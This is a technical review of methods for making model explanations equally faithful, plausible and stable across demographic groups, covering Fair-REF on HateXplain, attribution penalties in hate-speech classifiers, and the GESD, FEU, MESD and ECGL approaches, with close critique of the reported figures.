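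These gaps are hard to trust. The dataset has only 44 sessions, and if each session has one yes-or-no rating, the gap between two groups' shares can't fall between 0.977 and 1. Yet the paper reports a gap of 0.997, so the researchers must have calculated it in some other way.

### Fair-REF

The second method, Fair-REF, targets plausibility. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) developed it for hate speech detection in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*. They used HateXplain, which contains 20,148 social media posts that human annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their label (the rationale) and recorded which group each post was about. The protected attribute is therefore the group a post is about, not the group its author belongs to. The researchers compared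 eight groups: African, Arab, Caucasian, homosexual and Jewish people, Muslims, refugees and women.

Talukdar and colleagues score an explanation by ranking a post's words by attribution and checking whether the words that annotators highlighted come near the top. Suppose annotators highlighted two words of a five-word post, and the explainer ranks them first and third. The share of highlighted words in the ranking so far is 1/1 at the first highlighted word and 2/3 at the second, which averages 0.83. This average is roughly the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the measure they use. The plausibility gap is the best-served group's average score minus the worst-served group's.

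The network is RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with three outputs that share one encoder. The first classifies the post. The second predicts which words annotators highlighted. The third is an adversary that tries to read the target group from the representation. During training, the computer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the adversary learns to find the group while the encoder learns to hide it. The losses add up as follows:

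$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{rationale}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{adversary}}$$

No term in this loss contains an attribution. Talukdar and colleagues compute Integrated Gradients and SHAP for the classifier only after training. They expect a representation with less information about the target group to produce more equal explanations, but they acknowledge that nothing guarantees this.

They trained versions with and without each part. They calculated plausibility and its gap using Integrated Gradients. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three labels.

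| Loss | Macro-F1 | Plausibility | Plausibility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 0.724 | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| With rationales | 0.732 | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| With adversary | 0.735 | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| With both | 0.739 | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Rationales did more than the adversary to raise plausibility. The adversary did more to equalise it across groups, reducing the gap by 0.022 on its own, compared with 0.028 for rationales and the adversary together. The pattern was similar with SHAP, where the gap fell from 0.049 for the task alone to 0.020 with both added.

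This fits poorly with one of the paper's main conclusions, that debiasing predictions does not by itself make explanations fair, because adversaries of this kind are a standard way to debias predictions, and here the adversary accounted for most of the improvement. The researchers base their conclusion on the finding that RoBERTa classified posts better than BERT, an older model, but still had a plausibility gap. However, a more accurate model is not necessarily fairer, and the researchers report no outcome gaps between target groups.

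### Figures that disagree

The paper reports the effect of the adversary's weight in both the main text and the appendix. The two accounts are consistent for the plausibility gap but not for macro-F1.

| Adversary's weight | Plausibility gap | Macro-F1, main text | Macro-F1, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.061 | not given | 0.754 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.737 | 0.745 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.738 | 0.725 |
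| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.739 | 0.734 |
| 1.0 | 0.024 | 0.733 | 0.733 |

In the main text, performance improves slightly as the adversary's weight increases to 0.5, so fairness does not seem to reduce performance. In the appendix, however, the network without an adversary performs best, and a weight of 0.5 lowers performance by about 2 points.

With a weight of zero, only the task and the rationales remain, so the zero-weight row in the appendix should match the second row of the earlier table. But the macro-F1 is 0.754 and the gap is 0.061 in the appendix, compared with 0.732 and 0.052 in the earlier table. If the appendix is right, rationales did not narrow the gap, because 0.061 is slightly above the 0.058 for the task alone.

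Other figures conflict too. The plausibility of BERT's explanations is 0.58 for women, the best-served group, and 0.47 for refugees, the worst-served. The difference is 0.11, but the same table reports a gap of 0.08. This error makes the baseline look fairer than it was, so correcting it would favour Fair-REF. RoBERTa's accuracy is 69.2% in the main comparison and 74.8% in the ablation, and its "overall accuracy" in a table on plausibility is 84%. Fair-REF's accuracy is 76.3%, which is 7.1 points above the first figure and 1.5 above the second.

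Training time could explain part of this. The researchers trained Fair-REF for 20 passes through the data and the baselines for 10. If the RoBERTa in the ablation was also trained for 20, most of the 7-point advantage came from longer training. They also used a single random seed throughout, so we can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

The SHAP gap of 0.020 looks suspiciously small. The researchers computed SHAP for only 1,400 entries across the eight groups, and their published effect size implies that scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25 across posts. In a sample that small, eight groups with identical true plausibility would typically show a gap of about 0.05 by chance. The Integrated Gradients results are more reliable in this respect because they rest on nearly 27,000 entries.

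A weakness of the plausibility measure is that it depends partly on how many words annotators highlighted. Ranking words at random gives a score of about the share of words highlighted. If annotators highlighted 30% of the words in posts about women and 20% in posts about refugees, random explanations would score about 0.30 and 0.20, so a gap of 0.10 would appear without any model. The researchers don't adjust for this. Annotators may also agree less about some groups than others, which would lower plausibility for those groups regardless of how the model behaved.

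### When everyone's explanations get worse

A gap in explanation quality between groups also closes if explanations get worse for the better-served group. Suppose explanations have an average quality of 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. One training run raises the women's average to 0.85, while another lowers both averages to 0.5. A developer who looks only at the gap would prefer the second run because it has none, even though it leaves both groups with worse explanations.

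Zhao and colleagues' measures cannot detect a drop in explanation quality that affects both groups equally. The ratio gap depends on which explanations rank in the top K per cent, so it stays the same if the quality of every explanation halves. The value gap halves, which counts as an improvement. Their penalty also makes such a drop possible, since a network that gives every applicant the same representation has no distance between groups. Hiding a feature would then change nothing, and every explanation would score 0. They do not report average fidelity for either group, so the published results do not rule out a smaller drop in quality.

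A less extreme collapse can also hide a remaining gap. The fidelity gap between the sexes almost vanished when Balagopalan and colleagues removed most information about sex from the intensive-care records. But the new models predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so an explainer that always predicted survival would agree with them nearly all the time. The gap in how well the explainer ranked patients was still as high as 6.6 points.

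Fair-REF does better here, at least on the published figures. Its explanations were more plausible than BERT's for every group, with scores rising from 0.58 to 0.63 for women and from 0.47 to 0.60 for refugees. The gap narrowed because the worst-served groups gained most. Some of the gain came from switching to RoBERTa, which had already raised the refugees' score to 0.56.

Reporting the quality of each group's explanations alongside the gap takes no extra work and would expose a collapse in quality. A developer could also train for the quality of the worst-served group's explanations instead of the gap, which neither team tried. Making other groups' explanations worse would then not improve the training objective.

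### Plausible explanations of the wrong reasons

Higher plausibility is an improvement only if the model has started to use the words people consider relevant. Fair-REF might achieve this, because predicting the rationale forces the shared encoder to process those words. But the classifier is a separate output, and its prediction can still depend on something else.

Talukdar and colleagues score Integrated Gradients in a way that makes this harder to check. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so each word gets a list of contributions. The researchers reduce this list to its length as a vector, which is never negative. A word that counted strongly against the label "hateful" therefore looks the same as one that counted strongly for it, and the contributions no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

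Talukdar and colleagues could have tested fidelity by removing the highest-ranked words from each post and measuring, separately for each group, how far the model's confidence fell. This measure, called comprehensiveness, follows the same idea as Zhao and colleagues' hidden feature. Talukdar and colleagues report no such test, though they warn readers not to confuse plausibility with fidelity.

Other work on HateXplain suggests that more plausible explanations do not always have higher fidelity. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.28 between plausibility and a version of comprehensiveness, so more plausible explanations tended, if anything, to have slightly lower fidelity. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), training on rationales raised the overlap with human highlights from 0.019 to 0.572, but the model's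 explanations scored lower on comprehensiveness than LIME's explanations of BERT-HateXplain, an earlier model also trained on the rationales.

Plausible explanations can also make people less critical. Popoola and Sheppard's survey describes an experiment by Lünich and Keller in which students judged a simple decision tree's explanations to be fairer than a complex model's, although the decisions were equally biased. A moderator who sees the insult highlighted in every post, whichever group it targets, has little reason to suspect that the model is reacting to the group's name.

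## Hate speech detection: explanations used to detect, to select and to train

Hate speech usually names its targets, so a classifier trained on it can learn to treat the names as signs of hate. According to *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), such classifiers wrongly penalise neutral and even anti-racist comments. Attributions can reveal this problem by showing how much a word like "Muslim" added to a comment's score.

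Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested three uses of these attributions in one study. They used them to flag biased predictions, to choose the fairest of several models, and as a penalty during training. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who developed GPF.)

### Swapping one word

A classifier might add up the contributions of the words in a comment and flag any comment with a total above zero. In the neutral comment "The Muslim family next door invited us to dinner", "Muslim" might contribute 1.2 and the other words −0.8, so the total would be 0.4 and the classifier would flag the comment. If "Christian" replaced "Muslim" and contributed only 0.1, the total would be −0.7 and the comment would stay up.

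The researchers measure this with individual unfairness, the change in the predicted probability when they swap the identity word for another group's. Under the usual conversion, a total of 0.4 becomes a 60% probability that the comment is toxic. If swapping in "Christian" gives 33% and "Jewish" gives 31%, the average after swapping is 32%, so individual unfairness is 28 percentage points. They call the identity word's attribution, here 1.2, the model's reliance on that word.

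The study used comments that mention Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. It excluded comments with slurs, since a slur is a reasonable ground for calling a comment toxic. The comments came from two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. These are less independent than their names suggest, because *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* describes the Jigsaw data as an archive from the Civil Comments platform.

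The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa as classifiers. They also prompted three small chat models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to judge comments without further training.

### Flagging biased predictions

For each of 16 explainers, the researchers calculated the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness across the test comments. The table gives some of the results for race on Civil Comments. For gradient-based explainers, they reduced each word's list of contributions to either its mean or its length as a vector. Occlusion masks a word and records how much the prediction changes. Attention is the set of weights a language model uses to combine information from different words.

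| Explainer | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Plain gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The best explainers detect individual unfairness fairly well on BERT. On Qwen3-4B, even the best correlation, 0.32, accounts for only about 10% of the variation in individual unfairness, and Kernel SHAP is nearly useless. On BERT, Integrated Gradients had higher fidelity with the mean than with the length but a lower correlation with unfairness, so higher fidelity did not mean better detection.

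Occlusion succeeds partly because it measures something similar to individual unfairness. Occlusion measures how a prediction changes when a word is removed, while individual unfairness measures how it changes when the word is replaced with another. An auditor with a list of identity words could skip the attribution and swap the words directly, using one extra query per comment for race and two for religion. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B because it masked every word in turn. The gradient took 0.24 seconds but requires the model's weights. Attributions are more useful when a swap would produce nonsense, such as a comment about Christians fasting for Ramadan.

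Explanations can also help an auditor decide what to read first. The researchers sorted 4,000 of Qwen3's predictions about race by the length of the identity word's gradient and flagged the top half. Individual unfairness averaged 5.02 points in that half and 0.09 in the other. Some of this difference may reflect the model's uncertainty. A prediction near 50% moves easily whichever word changes, so its gradients may be large for every word. Normalising the attributions might correct for this, but the researchers found that raw scores worked best. They do not report how well an auditor would do by flagging the predictions the model was least sure of.

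Asking Qwen3 whether bias had influenced its predictions worked much worse. It flagged just 86 of the 4,000 predictions, and those 86 had less individual unfairness than the rest (0.07 points against 2.59).

Annotators used explanations of 48 predictions to rate how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when the explanations showed occlusion scores without signs, but only 0.12 when they showed the norm of gradient times input, which annotators found easiest to interpret. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they are another reason not to judge an explanation by how clear it looks.

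### Choosing the fairest model

A developer with several candidate models might pick the one that relies least on identity words. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tested this approach on versions of each model that they had trained or prompted in different ways to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average reliance on identity words in a validation set of 500 comments (200 for religion), then compared this ranking with the ranking by individual unfairness on the test set.

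No explainer consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness on the validation set. For the chat models, that simple measurement ranked the versions perfectly, while using explanations to pick the fairest version was less reliable than ranking them at random. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues advise against using explanations to select fair models.

They suggest this is because methods for reducing bias also change the attributions, which makes attributions hard to compare across models. Suppose identity words have an average attribution of 0.10 in one model and 0.05 in another. If all the second model's attributions are half as large, identity words matter just as much in both models, even though the second looks fairer. Comparisons within a single model do not have this problem.

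The researchers also tried to predict which version would have the smallest gaps between groups in accuracy and error rates. Neither the explanations nor the same gaps on the validation set predicted this better than chance. If a developer picks a model for its small gap on a few hundred comments, that gap may therefore be due to random variation.

### From deleting words to penalising them

The idea of penalising identity words goes back at least to Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and listed 25 words for groups, such as "muslim" and "black". To the usual loss they added the squared attribution of each listed word:

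$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{w} \phi(w)^2$$

They tested the result on hateful and ordinary Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the listed words and that they assumed were not hateful. Unpenalised BERT had an F1 of 67.9 on Gab and classified 77.8% of the articles correctly. Deleting the listed words from all texts raised accuracy on the articles to 89.8% but cut F1 on Gab to 63.4. With a penalty weight of 1, accuracy on the articles was 90.1% and F1 on Gab was 66.7.

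Training with the penalty removed as many false alarms as deletion did, and the model missed less hate speech. With ten runs per method, the 3.3-point advantage in F1 is probably real, though the advantage was only 0.4 points on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues use a similar loss, but penalise the average size of the identity words' attributions instead of the sum of their squares. For the comment about dinner, the penalty is 1.2. With a weight of 0.1, it adds 0.12 to a prediction loss of 0.92.

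Suppose training reduces the contribution of "Muslim" to 0.1. The comment's total falls to −0.7, the same as with "Christian", and the classifier no longer flags it. The prediction loss falls to 0.40 and the weighted penalty to 0.01. Both terms improve because the annotators labelled the comment as harmless, so here the penalty only reinforces the effect of the label.

### When the group is the point

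"Muslims should not be allowed on this street" is hateful because it is about Muslims; the same sentence about cars would be about traffic. Suppose "Muslims" contributes 1.2 and the other words −0.3, so the total is 0.9 and the classifier correctly flags the comment. If the contribution of "Muslims" fell to 0.1, the total would be −0.2 and the classifier would miss the comment.

| Penalty weight | Total loss, "Muslims" at 1.2 | Total loss, "Muslims" at 0.1 |
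|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.90 |

Training would keep the word's contribution with the smaller weight and remove it with the larger one. Individual unfairness would not reveal the damage if the classifier also ignored "Christians" and "Jews", because it would then let through the same sentence about them. The measure can also miss the opposite fault. A classifier that flagged every dinner invitation from a Muslim, Christian or Jewish family would have no individual unfairness and no gap in false positives. Kennedy and colleagues' news articles would expose that fault, but Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues have no equivalent test.

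A network could avoid the damage by learning that an identity word matters only in certain contexts. Kennedy and colleagues chose an explainer, Sampling and Occlusion, that allows this. It uses a language model to replace the neighbouring words with many plausible alternatives, then averages the effect of masking the identity word. Suppose a network adds 1.2 points to a comment's score only when "Muslims" appears with a call to exclude them. Masking the word in the actual comment lowers the score by 1.2. If one in 20 of the sampled contexts calls for exclusion, the average change is 0.06, so the penalty hardly discourages the network from using this combination.

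In their experiments, penalising plain occlusion gave an F1 of 64.1 on Gab and the context-sampling version gave 66.7, with about the same accuracy on news articles. This difference fits the argument, although F1 varied by about 3 points between runs. The penalties in the 2025 study all use the actual comment, so they also discourage legitimate combinations of words.

Some current models already react too little to an identity word. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models from Chinese developers on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups. When the sentences differed only in the group named, most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared. But two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

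The models' stated reasons differed too. In 22 of the 30 templates where the worst model missed hate against women, the model described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same words targeted someone else. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. A penalty that further reduced the influence of the word "women" would push these models in the wrong direction.

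### The penalty against standard methods

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with penalties based on several explanation methods, trying five penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. They chose the weight with the best combined score for accuracy and fairness on validation data. Dimanov and colleagues had chosen theirs by accuracy alone, which may be why they found that suppressing attributions left outcomes unfair.

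The penalties consistently narrowed the gap between groups in false negative rates, the share of toxic comments the classifier misses. Other measures improved for some attributes and not for others. Accuracy usually changed little, though penalising occlusion on RoBERTa often reduced it more.

The table shows results for BERT and race on Civil Comments. "Word swapping" is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped and the labels unchanged. "Balanced labels" evens out the mix of toxic and harmless training comments across groups. The penalty is the version based on Integrated Gradients. The study gives two sets of figures for the unconstrained network, and the table lists each remedy after the set it belongs with.

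| Network | Accuracy (%) | False positive gap | False negative gap | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 78.4 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
| Balanced labels | 78.0 | 2.42 | 10.63 | 4.43 |
| Word swapping | 76.8 | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
| Unconstrained | 79.0 | 1.04 | 8.85 | 3.64 |
| Penalty | 78.0–78.6 | 3.34 | 2.14 | 2.98 |

The penalty cut the false negative gap by three quarters and lowered accuracy by about one point. It reduced individual unfairness by less than a fifth, so the researchers' combined score for accuracy and individual fairness was slightly lower than the unconstrained network's (86.7 against 86.8). The false positive gap tripled, and wrongly flagged comments are the usual complaint about these classifiers. The accuracy gap also grew, from 1.63 to 3.34, but the same figure of 3.34 is given for the false positive gap, so one of the two may be a copying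 error.

Word swapping reduced individual unfairness far more, as expected, because it trains the network on the same swaps that the measure uses. But it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and nearly doubled the false negative gap for race, although it narrowed that gap for gender and religion.

Penalties based on gradient times input reduced individual unfairness more than Integrated Gradients did, to 1.47 in one version and 2.76 in another. Word swapping alone reduced it to 0.55 in the same experiment, and combining word swapping with the stronger penalty reduced it to 0.001. The researchers do not report accuracy for the combination, so the network may have given nearly every comment the same score.

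Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues conclude that penalties almost always balance accuracy and fairness at least as well as standard methods. But the comparison favours the penalties, because the researchers chose a separate penalised network for each fairness measure, while the figures for each standard method come from the same networks on every measure. This is why the table gives a range for the penalised networks' accuracy. A platform has to deploy one classifier, and the one with the smallest false negative gap may not have the least individual unfairness.

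### Words missing from the list

A penalty on identity words requires a list of them. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tested a short list for gender, with five pronouns instead of 222 words for each sex. The short list still reduced bias, though slightly less than the full list did, and accuracy was slightly better.

Words that only suggest a group are harder to list than words that name it. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* gives the example of a classifier that no longer reacts to "Muslim" but still flags a harmless sentence because it contains "quran". The paper trains a second network to predict the group from the text and penalizes the classifier for attending to the same words as that network.

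In an experiment on Jigsaw comments about men and women, the researchers added this penalty to a network already trained against an adversary. The overlap in attention fell, but the decisions did not become more equal. The statistical parity gap rose slightly, from 0.030 to 0.033, and accuracy dropped from 79.2% to 76.1%.

### Auditing or retraining a moderation system

An auditor who can only query a classifier should start by swapping identity words in both hateful and neutral sentences. Wang and Song found the gap for women this way, through the models' ordinary interfaces. An auditor with access to the weights can also use gradients to decide which predictions to examine first, but should not use them to rank competing products.

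If the developer trained with an explanation penalty, the auditor should use a different explainer from the one in the penalty. In the 2025 study, attention became much worse at detecting bias in penalised networks, especially when the penalty used attention. Occlusion and the length of the plain gradient still detected bias.

An organisation that uses a chat model for moderation can change the prompt without retraining the model. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B not to rely on stereotypes or biases about religion, its false positive gap between religions fell from 21.1 to 4.7 points and its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.5%. For race, the gap fell from 7.1 to 4.3 points. The same kind of instruction reduced individual unfairness in all three chat models.

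A developer who can retrain has a reason to try the penalty if the classifier misses far more hate against one group than another, because it helped most there. Word swapping is the better first choice if the prediction changes with the group's name, and it needs no explainer. It is debatable whether the occlusion penalty in this study needs an explanation either, since it only compares predictions with and without the identity words. With any method, the test set should include neutral comments about each group and comments that are hateful only because of the group they name.

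## Making explanations equally stable across groups

Suppose a bank rejects an applicant and tells her that her debts were the main reason. It then corrects her recorded income by ten dollars. The decision stays the same, but the main reason is now her education. Both explanations may describe the model accurately, because the slope of a neural network's score can change sharply between two nearly identical records. But they are of little use to her, because she can't tell whether to pay off a loan or take a course, and a lawyer could not build a case on either explanation.

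One group can get unstable explanations more often than another. A network that learns from few women may fit men smoothly and women erratically, so small changes to a record alter the explanation more for a woman than for a man. Dai and colleagues found significant stability gaps between groups in 5 of 36 comparisons. Penalties on the content of explanations don't directly address this, because they compare explanations of the original records, not of slightly altered ones.

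### GESD step by step

Popoola and Sheppard measure the problem with the Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity (GESD). The auditor explains a person's prediction with both SHAP and LIME and averages the two lists of contributions. The auditor then makes N altered copies of the person's record by adding a little random noise to the features and replacing a few of them with a reference value such as the average. Each copy gets its own averaged explanation. The distance Δ between the original explanation and a copy's is the sum of the absolute differences, and the person's stability is:

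$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+\Delta_k}$$

A score of 1 means that the explanation never changes. GESD is the difference between the groups' average stability. Here are the two applicants from the loan example, with one altered copy each and invented changes:

| Applicant | Original (income, education, debt) | Altered copy | Distance | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.9, 0.2, −0.6 | 0.8, 0.2, −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
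| Woman | 0.3, 1.1, −0.9 | 0.6, 0.8, −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

If these were the group averages, GESD would be 0.28. For more than two groups, Popoola and Sheppard instead use the variance of the group averages, which would be 0.02 for the same two numbers. They define GESD as the difference when there are two groups but refer to the variance formula when they describe their experiments, so it is unclear which they report.

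Replacing features with their averages can by itself create a gap in stability between groups. Suppose a bank's score is 0.8 × income, and an applicant earns 2 units more than the average. SHAP gives her income a contribution of 1.6, which drops to 0 when the auditor substitutes the average. For someone 0.2 units above the average, the contribution drops from 0.16 to 0. The overall average is closer to the larger group's average, so a minority with different incomes will tend to get lower stability scores even from a model that treats everyone identically.

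As with EDiff, a network can lower GESD by shrinking its contributions. If the contributions in the table were a tenth as large, the GESD would be 0.05.

The measured disparity also depends on the explainer. On recidivism data, LIME alone showed a significant difference in stability between groups for both a logistic regression (p = 0.01) and a neural network (p = 0.008). SHAP alone showed no significant difference for either model (p = 0.96 and 0.25). Popoola and Sheppard see this as a reason to combine explainers, since one may detect a disparity that another misses. But LIME relies on random samples and can give different explanations for the same record, so some of the disparity may come from LIME rather than the model.

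### Searching instead of penalising

SHAP and LIME are too slow to recompute at every training step, and LIME's sampling doesn't give usable derivatives. Popoola and Sheppard therefore leave the training loss unchanged. Their scheme, FEU (Fairness–Explainability–Utility), trains many networks with different settings and looks for good ones. It varies the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the threshold for a positive decision.

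The search uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with random settings, trains a network with each and scores it on AUC, the statistical parity gap and GESD. It favours networks that no other network beats on all three, then mixes and slightly alters their settings to train the next generation. The search produces a set of networks with different trade-offs between the three measures, and the developer picks one.

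A set of trade-offs can contain good compromises that a weighted sum would never select. Suppose three networks have these shortfalls from the best available result, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Network | Shortfall in AUC | Shortfall in stability gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

With a weight of w on AUC and 1 − w on the stability gap, A scores 1 − w, C scores w and B always scores 0.6, where lower is better. At any weight, either A or C scores 0.5 or less, so B never wins. Popoola and Sheppard instead use the Chebyshev rule, which scores each network only by its largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights, that is 0.5 for A and C but 0.3 for B, so B wins. The rule still requires weights, and they chose 0.4 for AUC and 0.3 for each of the other two aims. But a developer can change these weights after seeing the options, without retraining.

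The search takes a lot of computation. A population of 50 networks over 20 generations would require 1,000 training runs, each followed by thousands of SHAP and LIME explanations. The search can also find only networks that ordinary training happens to produce, whereas a penalty changes the training objective.

FEU's three aims leave some loopholes. AUC doesn't depend on the decision threshold, and neither does GESD if the explainers work on scores. The search can therefore shrink the parity gap by choosing a threshold that approves nearly everyone, without worsening the other two measures. Short training at a low learning rate also tends to produce scores that vary little and have small feature contributions, which lowers GESD.

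### FEU against reweighing

Popoola and Sheppard used German Credit, the recidivism data, and school students' mathematics and Portuguese grades to compare FEU with three methods for making outcomes fairer. Reweighing, which gives some training records more weight than others, ranked first on GESD in their table, and FEU ranked second.

| Dataset | AUC | F1 | Parity gap | GESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
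| German Credit | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.69 | 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.01 / 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.002 / 0.004 |
| Recidivism | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.76 / 0.98 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.007 / 0.01 |

FEU never had a lower GESD than reweighing, a method that ignores explanations. The paper's text says that FEU also did better on outcome fairness, but its parity gap was the smallest of the four methods only on German Credit. On the Portuguese data, FEU had the highest AUC and the lowest F1, which suggests that its threshold was badly placed.

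The comparison between Reweighing and FEU is partly one of model types, because Reweighing used a logistic regression and FEU used a neural network. Popoola and Sheppard suggest that a neural network's more complex decisions lead to less even explanations. FEU had a lower GESD on all four datasets than the adversarial method, which also used a neural network. However, FEU had an advantage because it scored its candidates on the test data.

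Most of the gaps are also too small to interpret. Each GESD is calculated from 100 people. If stability had a standard deviation of 0.1 and each group had 50 people, the measured stability of two groups with identical true stability would typically differ by about 0.016 by chance.

### Groups that overlap

A model might give stable explanations to women as a whole and to Black people as a whole but not to Black women. *MESD* extends the measure to such combinations and makes several repairs. It scales each explanation, as FairX does, so shrinking every contribution no longer helps. It also compares people with the same true outcome and pulls the averages of small groups towards the overall average:

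$$\tilde S = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,S + \frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}\,\bar S$$

Here n is the group's size and λ controls how strongly the group's score is pulled toward the overall average. With λ at 20, a group of 20 people with a stability of 0.65 gets an adjusted score of 0.70 if the overall average is 0.75. The adjustment reduces noise, but if the disparity is real, it hides half of it in this example and a larger share for smaller groups.

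The final step is meant to emphasise the worst-served groups, but the published formula can leave them out. It assigns each pair of groups a risk based on the less stable of the two, sets a threshold near the top of those risks and counts only pairs above it. With four groups, the least stable group belongs to three of the six pairs, so those three tie for the highest risk. A threshold at the top 10% or 20% equals that highest risk, so no pair exceeds it and the score is zero. The reported scores are above zero, so the researchers must have used a lower threshold or a different formula.

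They repeated the search with the new measure, calling it UEF, and this time every method used the same network. The clearest result is for the recidivism data, where they report each group's stability. The worst-served group's score rose from 0.73 with the unconstrained network to 0.89 with UEF, and the other three groups' scores rose from 0.85–0.88 to 0.91–0.92. The gap narrowed and every group's explanations became more stable, but F1 fell from 0.988 to 0.937.

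Elsewhere the differences were tiny. MESD fell from 0.0012 to 0.0006 on Adult and from 0.0006 to 0.0004 on German Credit. Raising the noise in the altered copies from 0.01 to 0.5 was alone enough to increase MESD from 0.001 to 0.006 on Adult. The search again scored its candidates on the test data.

Two further results are puzzling. On Adult, SHAP alone gave the highest MESD, although LIME had shown larger disparities than SHAP in the GESD study. On German Credit, putting half the weight on explanation stability selected the network with the largest stability gap of the options shown.

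### Stating a limit instead of a weight

A bank might require its stability gap to stay below 0.05. Developers can't specify that limit directly with a penalty weight or a set of trade-offs. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should train under an explicit constraint whenever a requirement is non-negotiable.

One of their reasons is the problem with network B. They prove that in some problems no fixed weight leads to the best solution within the limit, because every weight either breaks the limit or overshoots it and sacrifices performance unnecessarily. Another is that weights are hard to tune. In one example, a developer who wanted a network with at least half its parameters switched off needed seven complete training runs to find a suitable penalty weight. The effect of a weight can also be irregular. When Popoola and Sheppard varied the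 weight of the CEC penalty on German Credit, CEC dropped sharply between 0.1 and 0.5 and then levelled off, while the equalized odds gap became erratic above 1.

Their last reason is accountability. A regulator can check whether a gap is below 0.05, and a bank that raises the limit to 0.10 has visibly relaxed its standard. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the standard, but it looks like routine tuning.

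Ramirez and colleagues still accept penalties or a set of trade-offs for soft preferences, and they warn that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. Explanation stability is a soft preference for most lenders today, since no regulator has set a limit for it. If a regulator did, a constraint would be the natural way to train a model to meet that limit.

### Explanation Constraints Guided Learning

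Shahbazian (2025) applied the idea to medical models in Explanation Constraints Guided Learning (ECGL). Each requirement takes the form g ≤ 0. For a limit of 0.10 on an explanation gap, g is the gap minus 0.10. Training minimises an augmented Lagrangian:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \sum_i \lambda_i g_i + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i \max(0, g_i)^2$$

The multiplier λ changes during training, unlike a penalty weight. After each step, it grows by μ times the remaining violation. Suppose the largest allowed gap is 0.10, the current gap is 0.30, λ is 0 and μ is 1. The violation of 0.20 adds 0.02 to the loss, and λ rises to 0.20. If the next step cuts the gap to 0.20, λ rises to 0.30. It keeps rising, which penalizes the violation more heavily, until the gap reaches 0.10.

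In ECGL the multiplier never falls, whereas in the version Ramirez and colleagues describe, it falls again once the model is safely within the limit. With λ stuck at 0.30, shrinking the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 still lowers the loss by 0.015, so training keeps giving up accuracy to shrink a gap that is already within the limit. ECGL also adjusts the constraints during training, which undermines the case for stating a limit in advance.

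The experiments provide little evidence about explanations. On a diabetes dataset of 768 patients, the constraints applied to predicted probabilities. For example, 84% of patients with a glucose level above 170 had diabetes, so the model had to predict a high risk for them. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.6%, which is six more correct predictions if the test set contained a fifth of the patients. The equalized odds gap stayed at 0.34. It is unclear which groups this gap compares, because the dataset's size and features match those of a well-known dataset whose patients are all women.

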